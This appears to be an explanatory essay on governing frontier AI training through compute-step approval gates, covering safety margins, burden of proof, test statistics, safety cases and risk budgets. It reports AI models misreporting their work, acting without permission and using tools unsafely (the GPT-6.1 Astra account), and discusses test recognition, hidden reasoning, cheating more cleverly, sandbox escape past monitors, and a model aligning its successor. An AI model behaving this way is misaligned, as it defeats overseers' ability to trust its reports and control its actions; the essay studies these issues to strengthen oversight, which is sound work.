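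Another option is to set the margin in units of risk. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of government guidance with company policy, tentatively suggests placing the risk threshold for ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels, 100 times lower than the threshold for ASL-4, the next level up. If ASL-4 began at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. This avoids converting compute into capability, but someone would have to estimate very small probabilities for events that have never happened, and a 100x margin in risk could correspond to almost any difference in compute.

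### The EU's safety margin

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to decide whether each serious risk from a model is acceptable, and to apply a safety margin when they do so. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment, which covers e and part of s;
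- limits of the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments in the past, which is u;
- the possibility that safeguards fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The formula does not include safeguard failure because T is the danger threshold for a model without safeguards. Safeguard failure matters when a developer argues that its model is above the threshold but well protected.

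The Code gives no number for the margin. Each company proposes and justifies its own, although the Code also provides for external evaluators. Leaving out a number avoids false precision, but two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions.

Using past accuracy to set the margin would suit a ladder of gates particularly well. At each gate the developer would forecast how the next model will perform, and the certifier could later compare the forecast with the result. If the model at 3C performed as the developer had expected a model at 5C to perform, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.7, and the certifier could require that developer to use a u of at least that value at the next gate. After three or four steps, the margin would be based on a record of measured errors.

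### What an international gate could copy

The most useful parts of the company policies are their procedures. A gate could copy their use of both a compute limit and a time limit, since each catches gains that the other misses. It could also copy the rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold if its distance from that threshold is uncertain. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model turned out to have already crossed a threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to its parameters, decide whether to delete them, and then revise its testing policy.

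Under that procedure, if a test gave a warning, Anthropic could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training once it had updated its policy. That is reasonable when tests are new and crude. At a gate, the certifier would have to decide whether a warning was false, because the applicant always benefits if it is judged false.

The companies' numbers would be poor models. The companies chose them without publishing evidence that a test could reliably give a warning 6x early, and could change them at will. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind and notes that developers may update them as they learn more. This flexibility is sensible for a company's own policy, but a shared gate needs a margin that stays fixed while anyone is applying. The certifier could review the margin between steps, widening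 it after any unpleasant surprise and narrowing it only when the record of past forecasts justified doing so. The gate would also need one definition of effective compute for all applicants, with a common baseline.

An international gate would remove much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as one reason for loosening its policy, because rivals would face the same limit. Anthropic already commits to following its own industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Its other reason, the ambiguity of the tests, would remain and would matter more, since a refusal could hold back a whole industry on the basis of a disputed score.

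The easiest way to reduce the margin is to test more often, because s is the only one of the three factors that a certifier can set directly. On the ladder of 3x steps, adding a test after the first 2x of each step, as in OpenAI's original schedule, would lower the margin from 30x to 20x. But partly trained models are harder to test, because they have not had all their fine-tuning and, as Anthropic warned, performance may not rise smoothly with compute during a run. These tests would therefore need a larger u, and if u rose from 2 to 3, the margin would return to 30x.

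## Who carries the burden of proof, and how sure must they be?

A margin of 30x or 40x is useful only if somebody can show that a model lies that far below the danger threshold. The evidence will often be ambiguous, and the decision then depends on who carries the burden of proof. Weak evidence leads to a refusal if the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, but to an approval if the authority must show that the model is above it.

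AI law, including the EU AI Act, mostly puts the burden of proof on the authority. Requiring approval before each increase in training compute shifts that burden to the developer only if the certifier can reject an application without showing that the training run is dangerous. Otherwise, the developer only has to complete the paperwork.

### What each mistake costs

A wrongful approval leads to a model more dangerous than anyone intended. If someone steals the model, nobody can recall the copies. A wrongful refusal delays useful products and research, including safety research that needs stronger models. It may also lead a company or country to conclude that the approval process is unfair and not worth respecting. The developer can usually reapply with better evidence, though, so the direct harm is often some months of delay.

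These costs determine how sure the certifier should be. Let q be the probability that the model is above the threshold, A the cost of a wrongful approval and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving has an expected cost of q × A and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R, so the certifier should refuse when

q > R / (A + R)

If a wrongful approval is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the certifier should refuse whenever q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 5 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 percent. Requiring an authority to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous before refusing it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is hard to defend when a wrongful approval could lead to a catastrophe.

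### The case for and against reversing the burden

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI should have to make a proactive case that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. They base this on industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, they give illustrative limits for each type of risk, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons.

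They also count poor understanding of a system as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger disaster, who said that damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights was a warning, and that surviving it did not guarantee the next flight would be safe. Similarly, several compute steps without an accident would prove little if the developer could not explain why nothing had gone wrong.

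A good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the best tools and the most knowledgeable staff. If the authority had to prove danger, a developer would benefit from every weakness in the tests, including small samples, low budgets and benchmarks that are too easy. Requiring the developer to prove safety would give it a reason to pay for better tests.

Critics can reply that proving a negative is very hard, so the requirement might amount to a ban. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis. A regulator that demanded proof of a risk below 1 in 100,000 might receive only invented numbers. The burden also favours rich companies, which can afford more testing, and gives a hostile regulator an easy excuse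 to refuse anyone.

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence beyond behavioural tests, including evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the company's security. But they acknowledged that research on model internals could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. The burden of proof is therefore easiest to meet for models that are clearly too weak to cause the harm in question, which are the models that would pass a cautious first gate.

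A gate could limit arbitrary refusals by dividing the burden of proof. The developer would first have to submit a complete file with results that fall below the capability ceiling even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Ambiguous results would count against the developer. The certifier could then refuse only by naming a specific flaw, such as a test that allowed too little computation.

### What a clean test record supports

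Suppose testers run a model 300 times and never see the dangerous behavior they are looking for. If the behavior occurs with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1 percent, 300 clean trials would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

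Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives the general rule:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a dangerous result to support with 95% confidence the claim that such results occur less than once in 10,000 trials. A single dangerous result raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Dangerous results seen | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
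|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 | 630,000 |

Developers can easily run 30,000 short prompts, but some trials involve people in a laboratory or a simulated attack that lasts for hours. They will rarely have more than a few hundred of these longer trials, which is too few to show that a rate is much below 1 percent.

### The limits of testing

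Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, because aircraft makers have to show extremely low failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

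Testing many copies at once helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a typical requirement for flight software, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such low failure probabilities.

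A developer might point to its record instead. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five compute steps without an accident, that is 6/7, or 86 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 98 steps without an accident. Even these figures are generous, because the formula is for repeated trials of the same thing, and each new model is designed to be more capable than the last.

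A series of small improvements can build trust if each version stays in use long enough to provide a convincing record and the changes are simple enough to understand. This supports small compute steps with time between them, but retraining changes a whole model at once, so its effects are much harder to trace than those of a new part in an engine.

Their most useful suggestion for a gate is to avoid depending on very high reliability. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that never allowed an assumed failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. A certifier could likewise limit how much credit a developer gets for clean tests, and require protections that would still work if the tests were wrong.

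### Why 300 runs may count as 50

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but trials in capability tests are rarely independent. Suppose testers choose 30 tasks and run the model ten times on each. If the model lacks a skill that one task requires, it will probably fail all ten runs, so the later runs add little information. A standard correction for groups of m related trials is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between trials in the same group. If r is 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent ones, and a clean record supports a success rate below about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Testers can't measure r from a clean record, so they have to estimate it from other data.

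The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses resampling to measure the uncertainty in its estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete. It redraws both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and recalculates the estimate each time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its suite contained only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Thousands of extra runs on these six would add little evidence about how a model does on other long tasks.

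Separate teams of testers are not fully independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that when several teams write the same program, their versions fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two evaluation teams may similarly both miss an unpublished technique.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. This matters especially for AI, because people trying to misuse a model look for prompts that the testers left out. No confidence interval accounts for this difference between testing and use, because it applies only to the tasks and conditions that the testers chose.

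### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still misbehave when handling some of the billions of requests that developers receive in a day. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 requests is 63 percent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare harmful answers without having to observe one. They measure each prompt's probability of producing such an answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses in every test. They then use only the ten prompts in the test set with the highest probabilities. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor, so they can extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

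For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the second is two thirds of the first. If the same factor holds for two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts, the logarithm reaches about −2.0, which is a 13 percent chance for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000. Testers with 1,000 prompts could report this forecast instead of reporting that they found no harmful answers.

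Jones and colleagues mostly tested requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A certifier could accept errors of this size if the gate's safety margin were large enough to cover them, and the forecast is better than assuming that a model poses no risk because it gave no bad answers in testing.

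The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people adapt their requests to what works, or when customers change how they use the model. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, because checking larger forecasts would have been too expensive.

### A laboratory trial with no significant difference

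The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology is the clearest example of why the burden of proof matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

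The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

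After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues planned an analysis that combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce the success rate or more than double it. People with AI also got further through the individual steps of the tasks.

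Suppose the rule is to refuse any model that at least doubles a novice's success rate. If the authority had to prove danger, it would fail because most of the interval lies below 2, and the developer would get approval. The certifier would refuse the same model if the developer had to prove safety, because the interval extends above 2. With the same data, the developer could meet that burden if the limit were a tripling.

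If the estimate follows a roughly log-normal distribution, the probability that AI more than doubles the success rate is about 13 percent. Under the cost formula, the certifier should then refuse if a wrongful approval is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

A larger trial would help. If AI made no difference and about 6.6 percent of people succeeded with or without it, researchers would need roughly 900 participants for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

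Even then, a trial of beginners would not show the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. Their participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Newer models and better tools could help more than those tested. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

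### Three successes in ten attempts

Small samples are also a problem when a model clearly can do the task. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

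For this result, the standard exact method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the true success rate. If the true rate were 6.7 percent, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 65 percent, three or fewer would be just as rare. AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The table shows the intervals for both versions and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

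| Model | Full attacks completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, in AISI's May post | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Any model that never succeeds | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview looks twice as good as the older one, but if the two were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Only the newer version completed AISI's second simulated attack, which supports a real improvement. Estimating a 30 percent success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 attempts, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens.

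The last row is the most worrying for a gate. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35 percent of the time, and a certifier who saw those ten failures might easily conclude that the model could not do the task.

Whether the exact rate matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. At 30 percent per attempt, five tries give an 83 percent chance, and even at the bottom of the interval, 30 tries would give almost 90 percent. The certifier therefore does not need a more precise rate for this kind of attacker. Against a defended network, though, a failed attempt might alert the victim. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a certifier could not use it to estimate success against a well-protected target.

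### Confidence and judgement

A 95 percent confidence interval is easily confused with an expert's statement that they are 95 percent sure. The interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments, if its assumptions hold. The expert is reporting a belief, which may reflect things that no test measured but may also be badly wrong.

Hong's trial is an example of how wrong expert forecasts can be. Before it, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without. Both groups did worse than predicted, and the expected gap did not appear. The planners also expected beginners to find growing cells hard, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. Because the experts underestimated some difficulties and overestimated others, a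 certifier could not correct their forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Judgement is still unavoidable, as Littlewood and Strigini show with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new data. In one of their examples, a system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. To conclude that it meets the requirement, an observer must have already been nearly convinced of that before testing. For a gate, the developer should therefore state its prior belief, the reasons for it and how much the tests changed it. If nearly all of its confidence came before testing, the certifier is mainly judging those reasons and should ask specialists who do not work for the developer to examine them.

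### When the interval straddles the threshold

Certifiers will often see intervals like 0.74 to 2.62, with the limit somewhere inside. If the developer carries the burden of proof, the basic rule is to compare the upper end of the interval with the limit. A developer with few trials will then fail more often, but can improve its chances by collecting more data.

The developer should not be able to keep testing until it gets a lucky result. If a model just over the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, five independent attempts give it a 23 percent chance of passing at least once. The certifier should fix the number of trials, the ceiling and the method of analysis before testing begins. Hong and colleagues did much of this by registering their main outcome before the trial started and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. If the result is unclear, the developer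 could run one further round, of a size agreed in advance, and the certifier would judge all the trials together.

More data will often settle the question. If a gate allowed a success rate of up to 50 percent on AISI's simulated attack, 3 successes in 10 attempts would be inconclusive. With 12 in 40, the confidence interval would be about 17 to 47 percent and the model would pass.

When no further test is practical, the certifier could approve a smaller step. Cutting the permitted growth from 3x to 1.5x would halve the required safety margin and let everyone gather evidence on a slightly stronger model. The certifier could also treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and require the matching protections, as Anthropic did when its tests were unclear. That is reasonable only if the protections already work, because otherwise the certifier would be giving the developer the benefit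 of the doubt on both the model and its protections.

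## What safety evidence is needed once a model could do serious harm?

Low scores on capability tests are evidence of safety only while a model stays below the danger threshold. Once a model has crossed the threshold, or may have, these tests can show that it could do serious harm, but not whether it would or whether anything would stop it. The developer then needs evidence about how the model behaves, who can use it and how well the protections around it work.

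In some areas, models would already be capable of serious harm at the first gate. OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic has judged its strongest models to be at CB-1, its level for known chemical and biological weapons. If a halt froze development at this level, a developer applying to go from C to 3C could still argue that its model cannot develop novel chemical or biological weapons. For hacking, it would need an argument that does not rely on the model being incapable.

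### The parts of a safety case

Developers can make that argument in a safety case, the third item in the gate file. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. A safety case has four parts:

- The claim is what the developer wants the certifier to accept, for example that a training run will not lead to an attack on outside computers.
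- The setting is the conditions under which the claim holds: who can use the model, which tools it has and which protections surround it.
- The evidence includes test results, logs, inspections and expert opinions.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that testers can check separately.

An approval covers only the setting it was granted for. A model that is safe in a sealed computer cluster may be dangerous with internet access, so a developer that wants to connect it needs a new safety case.

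A compute gate applies before the new model exists, so the safety case has to cover training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four types of argument. The table applies them to a gate.

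| Argument | What the developer claims | Evidence at a gate | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm | Capability tests with strong elicitation | The tests missed an ability |
| Control | Protections would stop the model from causing the harm | Testers' attacks on the protections | The model is better at attacking than the testers |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but would not | Tests of behaviour, training records, study of the model's internal workings | The model behaves differently outside tests |
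| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers' track record | The advisers are wrong or untrustworthy |

Clymer and colleagues reserve deference to AI advisers for much more powerful AI. Deference would be of little use at an early gate, because an adviser able to judge a model at 3C would probably need a safety case of its own.

Control is the most practical argument for a training run because developers can make it without knowing the model's goals, and testers can attack the protections and count how often they fail. Trustworthiness matters more after training, when many people use the model and the developer can no longer isolate it.

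### An example for a 3x step

Suppose the best model at C is skilled at hacking and its developer applies to train a model at 3C. The developer claims that no model will reach outside computers unnoticed during the run. The training cluster has no internet connection, and people may use the new model only for tests until a separate review.

The developer assumes, as a worst case, that the model will try to break out. It relies on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model can reach, and on monitors that stop the run when they detect an attempt.

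The developer has expert testers and the model at C attack the sandbox 300 times. None of the attacks succeeds, so by the rule of three the chance of a breakout, b, is below about 1 percent per attempt. The testers also stage 300 attempts to test the monitors. The monitors miss 6, so their miss rate, m, is probably below 4 percent.

Each real attempt can then end in one of three ways. The monitors catch it and the run stops, the model gets out unnoticed, or the monitors miss the attempt but the sandbox holds and the model can try again. The chance that the model eventually gets out unnoticed is

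b × m / (1 − m × (1 − b))

With b at 1 percent and m at 4 percent, this is about 1 in 2,400, however many times the model tries. This result depends on stopping the run at the first alarm. If the monitors only blocked the attempts they caught and let training continue, the model would have about a 33 percent chance of getting out unnoticed over 1,000 attempts. If the developer restarted the run after each of 100 alarms without fixing anything, the chance would be about 4 percent.

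A certifier should question two assumptions. The first is that the sandbox and the monitors fail independently, as the formula assumes. An attempt sophisticated enough to get past one may also get past the other, and if the monitors missed every attempt that got past the sandbox, the chance of an unnoticed escape would be at least 1 percent, about 24 times higher than the formula gives. The second is that tests using the model at C as the attacker show how well the protections will hold against a model at 3C. The certifier could therefore require the developer to pause at, say, 1.5C and have the partly trained model attack the sandbox before training continues.

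The case would cover only escape during training. Theft of the model and any use of it after the run would need separate arguments.

### What OpenAI wants before training continues

In August 2026, OpenAI similarly kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim. It doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

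OpenAI's guidelines have three technical parts:

1. Alignment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should check training data with AI agents and by hand, and avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way. They should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
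2. Containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using copies of the model saved during training, which would supply some of the evidence missing from the example above.
3. Monitoring. A live system should detect as many misaligned actions as possible and alert a person on call. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

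Under the operational guidelines, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. Staff would also write pre-mortems, in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. The people in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews.

These practices are sensible, but following all of them would not amount to a safety case. A developer could review its data, attack its sandbox and collect every signature without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Someone would still have to state a claim and connect the evidence to it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says that full implementation would be far ahead of current practice but still not a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He is also wary of listing risks one by one, since a list can omit the one that matters.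 He would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would be useful at a gate because they show how often the model tries.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a compute gate would also need a case for pretraining and for later use of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider process, in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees and another to move to outside customers. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring then. In effect, OpenAI makes a control argument for training and adds a trustworthiness argument as more people gain access.

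### When models notice the tests

The main evidence that a model is trustworthy comes from testing its behaviour, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested.

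Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. If the model recognised none of them, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the misconduct rate. If it recognised half of them, only 500 tests count and the limit rises to 0.6 percent. The 0.6 percent limit assumes that the recognised tests are a random half, but an artificial chance to steal data or disable a monitor probably looks more like a test than an ordinary coding task does. In the worst case, the model recognises every test of the behaviour that matters most, and the 500 unrecognised tests provide no evidence about it. A developer should therefore report how often a model recognises tests for each type of misconduct.

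Certifiers could enforce OpenAI's blocking levels, but if a model says less often that it suspects a test, they should also ask why. The tests may have become more realistic, which is an improvement, or the model may still be suspicious but no longer say so, which makes it harder to assess than before.

Developers' other main source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. For example, OpenAI says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. The September guidelines would keep this reasoning hidden from automated graders during training. Otherwise a model could learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade but no longer reliably shows what the model is doing. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

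Pachocki doubts that current alignment checks will stay reliable and expects models to become more aware of both tests and training. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to have other people look for flaws in their safety cases before anyone uses the models. A review at that stage would come too late to inform the decision about whether to train a model.

Weaker monitoring also undermines control arguments. In the example above, if the monitors missed 20 percent of attempts instead of 4 percent, the chance of an unnoticed escape would rise from 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 400. This is one reason OpenAI wants monitorability to be the first milestone.

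Developers can train models to misbehave less, but the results are hard to interpret. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that the model cheats less or that the detectors miss more. Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. He thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. The certifier could keep some detectors secret and out of training, so that the model does not learn to evade them.

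### A model that failed after training

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to build future models by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base model.

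An approval gate for training GPT-6.1 Astra would have relied on evidence from GPT-6 Astra, and that evidence would have been too favourable. Capability usually rises with each step, so a certifier can at least forecast it and set a safety margin. But alignment can get worse from one model to the next, and a margin measured in compute does not protect against that. Good behaviour in a model trained with compute C is therefore weak evidence about how a model trained with 3C will behave.

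Approval to train should therefore not include approval to use the resulting model, even inside the company. The certifier should also decide before training what happens if the model fails its alignment tests. For example, the developer could keep the model sealed, try to correct it at the same compute level, and not apply for 9C until a model at 3C had passed. The developer should not use a failed model to write training data or grade other models, since it could pass on its faults. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should keep track of such uses.

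Second, OpenAI's plan to reuse the base model suggests that it blames the later training for the problem, or at least thinks more of that training can fix it. If so, the developer should have to stop again between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testers would then have the actual base model at 3C and could run small amounts of reinforcement learning on it to see what it does.

The case is limited evidence that a company will stop a dangerous model. Sam Altman called the decision to withhold it part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads customers is a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety concerns both favored withholding it. The release of GPT-6 Astra was a harder test. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released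 it anyway. OpenAI withheld the model with clearly bad results and released the one with inconclusive results, but a certifier that required developers to prove safety would have refused both.

### Is it too early to rely on safety cases?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, opposes a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover's main argument has six steps:

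1. A company can create danger without deploying a model, because others can steal its models or the algorithms behind them.
2. Stopping may take longer than expected. Westover compares the system to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.
3. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
4. Auditors will therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, which will be confusing and controversial.
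5. Companies will be under great pressure to continue.
6. The system will therefore probably fail to stop dangerous models, and companies will carry on with a stamp of approval.

He also thinks that regulators could favour some companies, or pause for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. A promise to stop later is less convincing to other countries than stopping now. If a bad test result can block a model, companies have a reason to run fewer risky tests, so the public may learn less about what AI can do.

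His objections about theft and braking are weaker against a compute gate than against a check before deployment. At a gate, the certifier decides before the model exists and can refuse a developer with poor security. The safety margin also leaves room to stop before a model reaches the danger threshold. Once a model has crossed that threshold, this room is gone, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone can make a compelling safety case.

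Westover is probably right about trustworthiness arguments, because models can detect tests and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals. His point is weaker for a sealed training run, where testers can attack the protections and measure the results. Even that evidence becomes unreliable once the model is better than the testers at attacking the protections.

His alternative is to start with limits that do not depend on a safety argument, such as a compute cap or a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban lasting until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

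The best reply is that nobody can avoid judging risk. Lifland expects governments' decisions to be contested, but he would still let them block models because the alternative is to trust companies to judge the risks of their own work. Compute caps also require judgement, because someone has to choose the percentage and decide when to raise it. Westover himself accepts that risk assessment should inform the pace of AI, and he would ideally have a competent organisation continuously decide which research should go ahead.

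In August, Lifland and colleagues also gave reasons to prefer safety cases once assessors are competent. A fixed compute share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. Safety cases also allow more precise responses. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the best response is to withdraw that model until protections are in place, and slowing down alone would not do that. But they admit that companies would press assessors to find their models safe.

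Stepwise approval can combine a compute limit with safety cases. The limit would set the fastest permitted pace, and review of the safety case could delay a step but never make it larger. If the certifier accepted a bad argument, the developer would gain one 3x increase in compute, and the certifier would see how the resulting model behaved before deciding on the next increase. This arrangement would reduce the harm from poor judgement, but a single step could still be enough for a catastrophe, so the certifier would still need to judge each safety case well.

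## How much risk may each step carry, and how does it add up?

Even a good safety case leaves some chance of catastrophe, and that chance accumulates over a programme of several compute steps. A certifier therefore has to decide how much risk to allow for each step and for the whole programme. The total allowed for the programme is its risk budget, which is divided among the steps.

If every step has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps safely is (1 − p)^n, as with clean test runs. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

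1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 percent a step, ten steps carry a risk of 9.6 percent and twenty carry 18 percent.

### The limit of 1 percent a month

The best-known limit for AI is 1 percent existential risk a month, which Lifland and colleagues gave as an example in August 2026. It would apply to each company separately, and existential risk here means the risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI or dies out. By the formula, one company at this limit would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year and 30 percent over three years. Three companies at the limit would together reach 30 percent in one year.

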